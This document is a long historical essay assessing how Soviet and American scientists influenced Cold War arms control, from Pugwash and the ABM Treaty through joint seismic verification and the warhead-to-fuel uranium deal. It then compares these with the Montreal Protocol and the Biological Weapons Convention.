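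The minutes have weaknesses too. An American wrote them, and the Soviet scientists had good reason to be careful because a row of Soviet observers sat silently at the back of the room. Still, they suggest that the two sides compromised, rather than that the Soviet scientists were converted. The Soviet scientists had come to accept that defences were a proper subject for limits, and the Americans had accepted that the bargain had to include offensive weapons. In 1972 the governments signed the treaty on defences together with an interim agreement on offensive missiles, which looks closer to this compromise than to the Americans' 1964 proposal.

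### From the scientists to Brezhnev

A handful of men around Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, made the Soviet decisions on arms control. Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional ties to this circle, and so did their superiors at the Academy of Sciences, whom the leaders respected. The president of the Academy argued at an important meeting on offensive forces that the country should concentrate on deterrence. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting missile defences and a Soviet military official spoke against it. The political leaders learned of the quarrel, and a KGB man may have reported to them directly.

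The scientists could therefore have reached the leaders, but there is very little direct evidence that any of them urged Brezhnev or Kosygin to limit missile defences. At the December 1967 meeting, Millionshchikov said that it was too early to take the questions to governments. If he recommended them to one of his leaders, he said, the leader would examine him like a student, and he wouldn't know the answers. He may have been hiding his contacts. But if he was telling the truth, the scientist most likely to have urged the leaders to limit missile defences had not yet done so only six months before the two governments announced that they would negotiate.

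Sources also disagree somewhat about how good the scientists' access was. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists respect for scientists among the reasons they had privileged access to the Soviet leadership. This fits *The paradox of state strength*, which describes a closed state as hard to enter but easy to steer from the inside. But in 1967 Soviet scientists complained to Americans that the military was their main obstacle and always seemed to have "an inside track to Kosygin's ear". The CIA reported this remark in a comment attached to the National Security Council's copy of the intelligence report.

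More documents may not settle the matter. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1994), a set of interview notes, records Evangelista's remark that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) mentions the conferences' privacy and Pugwash's complicated structure as further obstacles. The Soviet government was so secretive that the absence of a memo from a scientist to Brezhnev is only weak evidence that no scientist ever spoke to him.

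Soviet officials eventually used the argument about strategic stability themselves, in public and in private talks with Americans. This shows that they understood it. They may have believed it, or they may simply have chosen terms the Americans would recognise as an offer to negotiate.

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Americans put the argument to Soviet scientists | Minutes and participants' recollections | Strong |
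| Soviet scientists changed their minds | Two American witnesses for 1964; the 1967 minutes, which show partial agreement | Good for some of the scientists |
| Soviet scientists took the argument to the leaders | Known connections, but hardly any record of direct appeals | Weak |
| The leaders believed it | Soviet statements that may have been tactical | Weak |
| The leaders agreed to the treaty because of it | Depends on ruling out other reasons | Weak |

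### Other reasons for the Soviet decision

Soviet leaders could have heard the same argument from American officials. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Dobrynin wrote that William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told him over lunch on 16 January 1964 that both countries could feasibly give up building a major missile defence. Millionshchikov was still deeply sceptical that month, so an American official had made the case to a senior Soviet diplomat before the Soviet scientists accepted it.

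The official and unofficial channels also overlapped. On 5 December 1967, three weeks before the Moscow meeting, American officials briefed the scientists who were going. According to the *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all of the American group thought the most useful result would be to bring the Soviets to official talks. The notes also list Soviet weapons that Washington wanted to know more about. In Moscow, Doty told his hosts that the group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's, although its members spoke as individuals. Even if a document showed that a Soviet leader changed his mind in January 1968, historians would find it hard to separate the scientists' influence from that of the policy they were helping to promote.

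The scientists had one advantage over Foster. Years of meetings had given their Soviet colleagues some reason to think them sincere, while a Soviet leader would naturally suspect an American official who advised him to stop building defences.

Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms control agreement of some kind, to improve relations with the United States. This can't be the whole explanation, since they would probably have looked for a smaller concession if they had expected missile defences to work. But they may not have expected that, because existing projects had gone badly and Soviet experts doubted the technology. If the leaders had already given up on it, the treaty offered them a diplomatic success while sacrificing almost nothing militarily, and they would have signed whether or not they believed that defences were destabilising.

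Evangelista thinks there was still considerable optimism in Moscow about missile defence, and that none of the other motives was decisive. If he is right, the scientists' warnings probably made the difference. The surviving evidence doesn't show which account is correct, and they seem about equally likely.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) give a more general reason for caution. They complain that scholars of the Soviet Union, including Evangelista, have produced dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced policy but only a few bare accounts of its economic and other material incentives. They were writing about the end of the Cold War, but the same imbalance could mislead readers about 1972. Evangelista does allow for such causes, and the Evangelista slides from 2023 list the rough equality of the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race and the memory of the Second World War as other influences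 on cooperation.

The Nixon administration had its own reasons for signing the treaty. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, senior officials valued it because it could check, if not halt, the Soviet strategic nuclear threat.

If the two accounts of Soviet motives are equally likely, there is a roughly even chance that the scientists made the difference. That would be remarkable for a few dozen professors, but it doesn't prove that unofficial talks have very large effects. If the Soviet leaders still believed in missile defence, the scientists mattered and the leaders gave up something real by signing the treaty. If they had already lost faith in it, the scientists changed little and the treaty had little direct effect. In either case, the Soviet stock of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, and the treaty's main benefit may have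 been that it made later negotiations easier.

### Participants' own claims

In September 1972, four months after the signing, Millionshchikov drafted a report to the Academy's leadership on fifteen years of Pugwash. He wrote that several of its proposals had become subjects of discussion between governments, which had used them in drawing up treaties. The Evangelista slides reproduce this passage and give the list of agreements that Millionshchikov traced to Pugwash:

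- the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963
- the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty
- the Seabed Treaty, which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor
- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty
- the interim agreement on offensive missiles

These are most of the important arms control agreements of the period. But Millionshchikov was asking for money, and Evangelista and colleagues describe the report as an attempt to justify continued government support for the Soviet Pugwash group. The report does at least show which argument he expected to persuade his superiors. They were in a better position than most people to notice a false claim, although they could hardly have checked how each treaty came about.

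Less than five years earlier, a colleague, the academician Alexander Vinogradov, had given a very different assessment. He said at the December 1967 meeting that no Pugwash proposal had been put into practice, and gave a complete ban on nuclear tests and a non-proliferation treaty as examples. Governments signed the non-proliferation treaty the following year, so part of the contrast reflects real progress. But the limited test ban was already four years old when Vinogradov spoke, and he evidently didn't count it as a success for Pugwash. He also had a motive to be negative, since he was urging his colleagues to fight harder for their proposals at home.

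Pugwash's present-day publications vary in how much influence they claim. British Pugwash's *Pugwash history* says only that it "contributed to the elaboration" of the 1963 and 1968 treaties, which is probably true. British Pugwash (2025) also describes a secret channel to North Vietnam in the 1960s, and quotes the former US defence secretary Robert McNamara as saying that it laid the foundation for the Paris peace talks. McNamara had been involved in the effort and later joined Pugwash.

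Kubbig, who was not a participant, goes further than Evangelista and argues that the Americans in Pugwash and in Doty's group radically changed the Moscow leadership's position on missile defence. The 1967 minutes support the part of this argument about small meetings, since Doty remarked at the end that the gathering had been far more productive than larger ones. But they don't show a radical change even among the scientists.

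### What Pugwash did not obtain

In 1963 Pugwash scientists wanted a ban on all nuclear tests. The governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but continued testing underground. They had still not agreed to a complete ban in 1986, when American and Soviet scientists set up seismic stations to show that one could be verified.

The scientists had no more success in cutting offensive weapons. Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, told the Moscow meeting that he had once thought 100 to 200 rockets on each side would be enough for deterrence. By Doty's count, the United States alone then had about 2,200 missiles and bombers. The participants also spent a session on Vietnam without agreeing on much. The Soviets wanted the Americans to stop the bombing and leave, while the Americans wanted Moscow to act as a go-between.

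These failures matter to anyone judging unofficial diplomacy by its most famous success, because a case chosen for its success can't show whether one dialogue in ten produces a treaty or one in a thousand. Studying that case can still be useful. If a few great successes account for most of the good that such dialogues do, the best case shows roughly how much they can achieve. A close study can also show step by step how influence works, which a table of a hundred dialogues can't. This case suggests that small, repeated meetings can change experts' minds even when relations between their governments are bad.

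One case also can't show which conditions were essential. Kubbig names three: the scientists raised an important subject at the right moment, built lasting networks, and looked for common interests. All three were present in 1972, along with well-connected Soviet delegates and leaders who already wanted an agreement, so we can't tell from this case what would have happened if one had been missing.

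The Evangelista slides raise similar doubts about applying the experience to China. Soviet scientists were valuable contacts partly because there were few others, while Americans and Chinese have had far more dealings with each other. The Soviet economy was falling behind from the 1970s, which gave Moscow a reason to save money on weapons, but the Chinese economy has been growing relative to the American one. Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders.

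### The end of the treaty

The treaty lasted thirty years, but the Soviet Union broke it in the 1980s by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989.

The United States ended the treaty by withdrawing in 2002. Pugwash (2002) blamed this partly on a small but well-placed group of missile defence supporters in Congress, especially the Senate, who used the Republican majority of the 1990s to make the subject a higher priority. Pugwash was hardly neutral about losing its proudest achievement, but its explanation is plausible and fits Evangelista's picture of open states, in which opponents of a policy can keep campaigning until they find a government that agrees with them. The administration of George W. Bush went ahead despite objections from Russia, China and many American allies. By then the treaty had lasted about a decade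 longer than the Soviet Union and the balance of power that produced it.

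## Joint technical demonstrations: seismic stations and warhead detection in the 1980s

In the late 1980s American and Soviet scientists set out to show that each side could catch the other cheating on an arms control agreement, first by detecting underground nuclear tests and then a warhead on a ship. Most of the equipment worked. The projects' effect on governments is harder to judge, partly because participants wrote most of the detailed accounts. Three people who helped run the projects wrote the fullest recent one, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). Frank von Hippel was chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, Roald Sagdeev directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, and Thomas Cochran was a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

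### Telling small tests from earthquakes

The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to police them. Seismometers pick up both earthquakes and explosions, which are harder to tell apart when they are small. *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes a technical conference in the late 1950s where Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about what the instruments could do, which theories were valid and how to interpret the data. The United States wanted up to five inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government refused (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025, *An appreciation*).

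A second worry was that a country could cheat by muffling a test. A bomb that goes off in the middle of a huge cavern pushes less sharply on the surrounding rock, so the seismic waves are weaker. Opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviet Union could weaken the signal by a factor of 300 this way, which von Hippel and colleagues call an exaggeration. If the claim were true, a 3-kiloton test would produce a seismic signal like that of 10 tons of explosive.

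Recording faster vibrations helps with both problems. An explosion releases its energy from a small space in an instant, so fast vibrations make up more of its signal than of an earthquake's. On 14 September 1979, a group of seismometers in Norway picked up a distant earthquake, which dominates the record at 1.2 to 3.2 vibrations per second (hertz). At 3.2 to 5.2 hertz, above the range that seismologists normally used for earthquakes, the record shows a tall, narrow spike. The spike came from a nuclear test in Kazakhstan that someone looking only at the lower frequencies could easily have missed. The test's yield was only 0.5 kilotons, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's.

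One good record doesn't show how often the method would work. Rapid vibrations tend to fade sooner as they travel, which is a reason to put seismometers inside the country that might cheat. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) cited an estimate by Evernden, Archambeau and Cranswick that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them in the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton even if the Soviets muffled their explosions completely. The estimate assumed that Soviet rock carried vibrations of 30 to 40 hertz well, which American seismologists had never been able to check near the Soviet test site.

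### The agreement of May 1986

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, citing doubts about verification. That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, von Hippel met Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a close adviser to Gorbachev. Von Hippel recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) that Velikhov suggested a credible third party might come and check that the Soviet Union was not testing.

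Cochran was working separately on a similar plan. He wanted to put seismometers around the Nevada Test Site, but realised that nobody would pay for a project that monitored only the Americans. A colleague suggested doing it in both countries. In January 1986 he drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev, but a Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also call on the United States to stop testing, which ended the idea, according to Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026).

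On 22 May 1986 Cochran presented the plan at a workshop that Velikhov and von Hippel had organised in Moscow. NRDC and the Academy would jointly run three stations around each country's main test site. Six days later Velikhov signed the agreement for the Academy, and he wanted the Americans back within about a month. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, obtained an export licence in just over a week, and sent 20 tons of equipment.

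When the team reached Moscow in early July, Soviet officials told them they did not have permission to visit the test site near Semipalatinsk. Cochran got around this by agreeing in a signed memorandum that recording nuclear weapons tests was "not necessary to the success" of the research. On 9 July the two teams set up the first station, at Karkaralinsk. By the end of August they had three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. Soviet workers then drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep to keep high-frequency seismometers away from surface noise.

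The memorandum mattered once the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987. Before each test, a military officer flew to every station to have the instruments switched off and sealed. The crews had trouble getting back to the stations, which were off about half the time during the first two months. Cochran argued that this did little harm because the aim was to catch secret tests, and NRDC now received advance notice of Soviet tests. He was right about the aim, but a host that can switch off the instruments can also hide a test, so a treaty could not have relied on such an arrangement.

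In the first week of September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues instead set off three large chemical explosions of their own in the region, according to Cochran's *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1989). They wanted to learn how sensitive the stations were, how well rapid vibrations travelled through the local rock, and how chemical explosions differ from nuclear ones and from earthquakes.

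Velikhov's article in Physics Today (1989) includes the project's recording of a 10-ton chemical explosion from 650 kilometres away. A 3-kiloton nuclear test would give roughly the same signal if a cavern muffled it by a factor of 300. The comparison is rough, and detecting a blast is easier than identifying it, since mines use explosives too. Still, the recording suggests that a cavern would be much less effective at hiding a test.

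The American half of the project went more slowly. In July 1986 Cochran expected a Soviet team in Nevada by November, as NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* reported. But the Reagan administration would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed stations unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a rival American method of measuring tests. The Soviet government would not let them accept this condition. The seismologists got seven-day visas and had to choose the sites while in California, using slides, rock samples and geological maps. Seismologists from the University of Nevada put temporary instruments at the three sites in February 1987, but their Soviet colleagues did not reach Nevada until 1988.

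### Did scientists act where governments would not?

The project seems to show scientists acting ahead of their governments. Hoffman (2010) concludes in *The Glasnost tours* that scientists could break through Cold War secrecy "on their own". Hoffman was not a participant and worked from documents that a Central Committee official had kept.

But those documents show that on the Soviet side the project was government policy, which scientists carried out and the propaganda department advertised. The Soviet party leadership formally approved it on 9 July 1986, the day the first station opened. The CPSU Central Committee's resolution, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), instructed the Academy, itself a state body, to assemble a team. It put Velikhov in charge and had the foreign ministry tell the Americans that the government supported the work. It also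 ordered an interview with Velikhov in the newspaper Pravda and a television report from one of the stations.

Velikhov seems to have pushed his government into it. The military strongly opposed the visit, according to Hoffman. Cochran has given differing accounts of whether Velikhov had permission to sign. In 1987 he said that Velikhov had obtained government approval for the basic idea by 28 May, but in 2026 he told Columbia University that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed. Probably someone senior agreed informally in May, and the leadership formally consented six weeks later, when refusing would have meant sending home a team of Americans and 20 tons of equipment.

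Velikhov's influence had limits. In February 1987 he proposed showing Americans a secret laser site that the Pentagon had described as an anti-satellite weapon. The Central Committee refused after party staff warned that visitors would notice how old the equipment was. Two years later, he did get a group of Americans into the site. *The paradox of state strength* would predict something close to this, with one well-placed adviser opening a closed state as far as its leaders would allow.

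The claim fits the American side better. NRDC was a private group, and the administration did not want its conclusion. But NRDC briefed the State Department before going to Moscow and took a noncommittal letter as permission to proceed. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) also mentions "quiet encouragement and assistance" from within the executive branch. Another article in Physics Today (1989) compares independent scientists to scouts who map territory that government experts can later occupy.

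The American government had turned down chances to put seismic stations in the Soviet Union, as NRDC later did. In 1979 it proposed an American station in the Russian city of Obninsk. The Soviets accepted a few months later, but by then the United States had decided it could not supply the equipment because of export controls it had imposed over Afghanistan. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, and the White House rejected the plan.

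### How officials used uncertainty

Meanwhile, American officials argued that they could not verify even a much looser agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. For most of the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes two mistakes behind this accusation.

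The first concerned how rock affects seismic waves. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens them, while the rock under Kazakhstan lets them through, so a Soviet test looks bigger than an American test of the same size. Americans had known about such differences since the 1960s, when the formula for Nevada gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska. The US government corrected for the difference from 1977, but only by about half as much as the data suggested, because it wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests.

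The second mistake was to treat the whole margin of error as room for cheating. Officials described their estimates as accurate within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. But the chance that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less is only about 1 in 40, and it is just as likely to measure 600 or more. A country that cheated could not choose the direction of the error, and if it cheated repeatedly it would almost certainly be caught.

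The factor of two was also too pessimistic, because it was based on the assumption that analysts used only one kind of seismic wave. Errors from different kinds of wave partly cancel out when the estimates are combined. With n independent methods, each accurate within a factor of two, the combined factor is 2 to the power 1/√n, which is about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. Stations inside the Soviet Union would have made it easier to combine methods.

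The administration preferred CORRTEX, a method in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and estimate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. It can't detect a secret test, because somebody has to drill the hole beforehand. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage. They thought that the more time the two sides wasted on irrelevant methods, the easier it would be to "stave off demands" for a complete ban on testing.

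Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine had a stake in this argument. Van der Vink worked for a university consortium that was installing seismic stations in the former Soviet Union, and Paine worked for NRDC. But Gaffney opposed a test ban, which makes his remark unusually good evidence. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be much better than well-calibrated seismic methods.

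That year the two governments measured each other's explosions in a Joint Verification Experiment. In Nevada, CORRTEX measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency reported that Soviet seismometers had measured it at 140. The CORRTEX reading was within the method's stated margin of error, so the discrepancy doesn't prove that seismometers were better, but it does show why one reading above the limit is weak evidence of a violation. In Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine calls the official experiments an attempt to take over from the private scientists and keep testing going. If he is right, the private project influenced government policy, but not in the way its organisers hoped.

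### From the House vote to the test ban treaty

On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the US House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for tests above one kiloton, as long as the Soviet Union did not test either. Paine was then an aide to Edward Markey, the congressman behind the measure, and had set up a display about the stations in the lobby that members passed through on their way to vote. He says even supporters of a test ban had given the measure no chance.

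This is the best evidence that the demonstration changed votes, although the House had already passed a resolution for a freeze on nuclear weapons, so many members needed little persuading. But Congress dropped the cut-off that autumn, when the two chambers reconciled their bills just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland. Paine moved to the Senate and tried for two years to pass a similar measure there, but failed.

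The law restricting American nuclear tests did not win enough support in the Senate until 1992, when the Soviet Union, which Americans had feared would cheat, no longer existed. In February 1989 Soviet tests had leaked radioactive material in Kazakhstan and set off a protest movement that eventually closed the test site. The last Soviet test took place in the Arctic in October 1990. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Von Hippel, 2019) traces the American law to a new Soviet moratorium in October 1991, which Boris Yeltsin confirmed while calling on the United States to reciprocate. France joined the moratorium in April 1992.

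President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed the law in October 1992. It stopped American tests for nine months, allowed at most 15 more, and ended them after September 1996 if other countries had stopped. The seismic stations can hardly have been the main reason the law passed, since the Senate had already seen their evidence and refused to act. They may have helped by keeping a test ban under discussion in Congress and weakening one argument against it.

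In 1993 the American weapons laboratories asked for all 15 tests. Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, first wanted to hear from outsiders, including von Hippel and a retired weapons designer, who doubted that the tests were necessary. Von Hippel recalls that one laboratory director then said, in effect, that the laboratories could accept a ban if they got as much money for not testing. O'Leary decided against the tests, and President Clinton backed her over his secretaries of defence and state. The laboratories got a large research programme. Independent experts probably made a difference, but they were Americans advising their own government.

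Negotiators in Geneva completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, thirteen years after the first station at Karkaralinsk, and opponents still cited doubts about verification among their reasons. The treaty has not entered into force because it lacks ratification by nine of the countries required, including the United States.

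Governments have mostly behaved as if it had. Since 1998 only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon. But the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes a 2020 State Department finding that Russia had carried out experiments that produced some nuclear yield, possibly inside a container. Von Hippel and colleagues reply that the American government has published no evidence for this. Seismometers may not be able to settle the matter, since they could miss an explosion that small. In late 2025 President Trump called for new American tests, although his energy secretary said that no nuclear explosions were planned "at this time", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

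### A warhead on a Soviet cruiser

Verifying limits on warheads is harder than verifying a test ban, because a warhead in storage produces no seismic signal. The Soviet Union wanted to limit American nuclear cruise missiles on ships. American negotiators refused, saying that nobody could tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one without an intrusive inspection. In 1987 von Hippel and Sagdeev set up a joint group to study this and related problems.

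Someone at the Soviet Academy had told Velikhov that an instrument could detect a warhead from a mile away. The joint group had calculated that this was impossible, and Cochran and Velikhov decided to test it. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy lent them the cruiser Slava, off Yalta on the Black Sea, with one nuclear-armed cruise missile in a launcher. Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, had objected, and the Soviets had rehearsed the visit for weeks because they feared the Americans would learn too much about the warhead.

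The best result came from a Soviet detector on a helicopter, which detected the warhead's neutrons from as far as 70 metres away. Warhead plutonium contains a little plutonium-240, whose atoms sometimes split on their own and give off neutrons. Americans and Soviets also measured the warhead's gamma rays with instruments held near the launcher.

So an inspector could find a warhead without opening the missile, at least if the missile was on a ship's deck and a helicopter was allowed to come close. The detector could not necessarily count warheads, and a navy trying to hide them could presumably add shielding. Cochran says he always knew the method could not verify a ban, and saw the plan as a chance to do some experiments.

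The joint group also proposed a way to verify, without exposing warhead designs, that a country had dismantled its warheads. Steve Fetter, one of its members, showed that trace elements in a reactor's graphite reveal how much plutonium the reactor has made. An American government laboratory later confirmed that the method works, but no arms control agreement uses it. The two countries have never jointly verified the dismantling of warheads. In the early 1990s a general in charge of the former Soviet warheads told Cochran's group that he would cooperate only if the American government took part, but it did not want Russians near its own warheads.

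Many of the group's papers appeared in Science and Global Security, a joint American-Soviet journal proposed by Sagdeev and launched in 1989. The journal still publishes technical work on arms control.

### From bomb uranium to reactor fuel

NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists also ran workshops with Soviet weapons scientists. At their October 1991 workshop in Washington, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written a book on the uranium market, approached Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy. Neff suggested that the Soviet Union dilute the highly enriched uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power plants. Mikhailov liked the idea, and Neff published the proposal in the New York Times a few days later.

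The governments adopted it within two years. In February 1992 Yeltsin, with Velikhov beside him, proposed to President Bush that Russia sell the uranium to the United States. According to the historian interviewing Paine for Columbia University, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney objected that the US Navy already had enough uranium. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, whom Velikhov had briefed, answered that private companies wanted to buy it. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and earned roughly $17 billion. The diluted uranium supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power plants. American laboratory staff visited the Russian facilities to check that the uranium came from warheads.

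The uranium deal has a much better record of adoption and compliance than the test ban, and historians can trace it from a conversation between two physicists to a signed contract. It is less clear how much credit the expert network deserves. Neff was a newcomer who, according to Paine, was not on the workshop's invitation lists. Experts on both sides already knew that they could dilute bomb uranium for reactors, and Neff contributed a way to sell it without wrecking the uranium market. But he needed to meet Mikhailov, whom NRDC knew from years of joint work.

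The deal also required little sacrifice from either government. Russia was desperate for money and had more warheads than it could use, and the United States feared that thieves would sell the uranium. Someone might well have proposed a similar sale within a year or two. But a delay could have been dangerous, because the uranium was in a collapsing country that could barely pay its guards.

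## Comparing cases: the ozone layer, biological weapons and gene editing

Pugwash and the seismic stations are famous partly because they seemed to produce results, so they can't show what separates successes from failures. Cases with different outcomes can help. In each of the four cases below, experts from several countries urged restraint over something dangerous, but governments responded very differently. Four cases can't give a success rate, especially since these are also fairly well known.

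### The ozone layer: scientists, DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases of low toxicity that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that this stability made them dangerous. CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and frees their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Each chlorine atom survives the reaction and can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

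In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas studied what followed, using more than 35 interviews as well as files from the US State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme. He describes a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. In his account, this community affected both how soon governments limited CFCs and how strict the limits were. Most importantly, it influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer. Other governments and companies, even any the scientists had not persuaded, then had to deal with a powerful state that wanted a treaty and a market leader that would accept one.

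The scientists did this while much was still uncertain. The predicted harm to health depended heavily on how fast emissions would grow, and was 90% greater if they grew by 2.5% a year instead of 1.2%. In 1985 Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported large ozone losses over Antarctica, which the models had not predicted. In September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused these losses, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Ninety-three countries agreed in 1990 to phase them out.

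Haas's definition of the community makes its influence look a little too certain. According to UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, he included Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American negotiators, along with Rowland, Molina and Farman. If the chief negotiator is a member, the community influenced the American position almost by definition.

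The ozone case is also weaker evidence about rivals than about allies, because the main dispute was between the United States and the European Community. The Soviet Union joined after negotiators added a clause that let it finish factories already in its five-year plan.

A different objection is that companies, not scientists, made the treaty work. Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that the chemical industry had "technological power", because governments relied on it to find out whether the world could do without CFCs. Governments never seriously considered setting up their own research programmes. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, and in 1986 it broke with the rest of the industry by supporting an international limit on the growth of emissions. Many observers suspected DuPont hoped to create a market for new chemicals that it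 could make sooner than its competitors.

In 1988, a year after governments signed, the industry did not expect to produce HFC-134a, the leading replacement for CFCs in refrigerators, on a commercial scale before 1993. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the objection, that governments signed because cheap substitutes were available. DuPont's interest in substitutes also came partly from the science, since it started looking for them in response to the controversy that Molina and Rowland began. In 1986 the company accepted only a limit on CFC growth. In March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs, days after an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well.

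Falkner's argument is stronger for the years after 1987. DuPont and some other producers invested in HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, while the British company ICI moved faster to chemicals that do not damage it at all. By the early 1990s the American government, which had once pushed for the stricter treaty, was more reluctant to restrict HCFCs than most European governments were. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic had the same science, but their positions followed their companies' investments. Those investments explain much of how quickly the treaty became stricter, although the scientists' work is probably why there was a treaty.

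Most countries have complied, but Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending production, and foreign donors paid it to close its last factories by the end of 2000. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Anyone with good instruments can detect a gas that spreads around the world, although in this case scientists took about six years to notice and report the problem.

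### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

The American scientists who opposed biological weapons in the 1960s had an argument that made inspections seem unnecessary. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the US government, argued that germ weapons added little to the nuclear deterrent the United States already had, and that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. If this was right, the United States was better off without biological weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own, so it didn't need to trust the Soviets or check on them.

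President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. Scientists probably helped to persuade him, but he had other reasons. American commanders had never found much use for the weapons, and the public was angry about chemical and biological testing after thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The convention does not provide for inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

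Soviet leaders kept their existing weapons programme and secretly expanded it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, urged them to use the new methods of molecular biology to make better weapons. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on medicines and vaccines. The virologist Viktor Zhdanov, who in 1958 had proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox, headed a secret council of scientists that guided the research. According to Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, the programme later produced smallpox virus by the ton.

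These academicians knew as much biology as Meselson did, but they did not share his belief that the weapons were useless. They also stood to gain from military money, which paid for equipment and research that helped Soviet biology catch up. The field had fallen far behind because Stalin had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Meselson's argument for doing without inspections was therefore sound only for the American side. Without inspections, a treaty could restrain both countries only if both saw no value in the weapons.

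Contact between scientists helped to hide the programme for a time, and did not expose it. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson found this plausible for years, and in 1988 he helped bring Soviet doctors to the United States to present their explanation to American scientists. In 1992, when Russia had become more open, he led a team to the city. The team found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, which contaminated meat could not explain.

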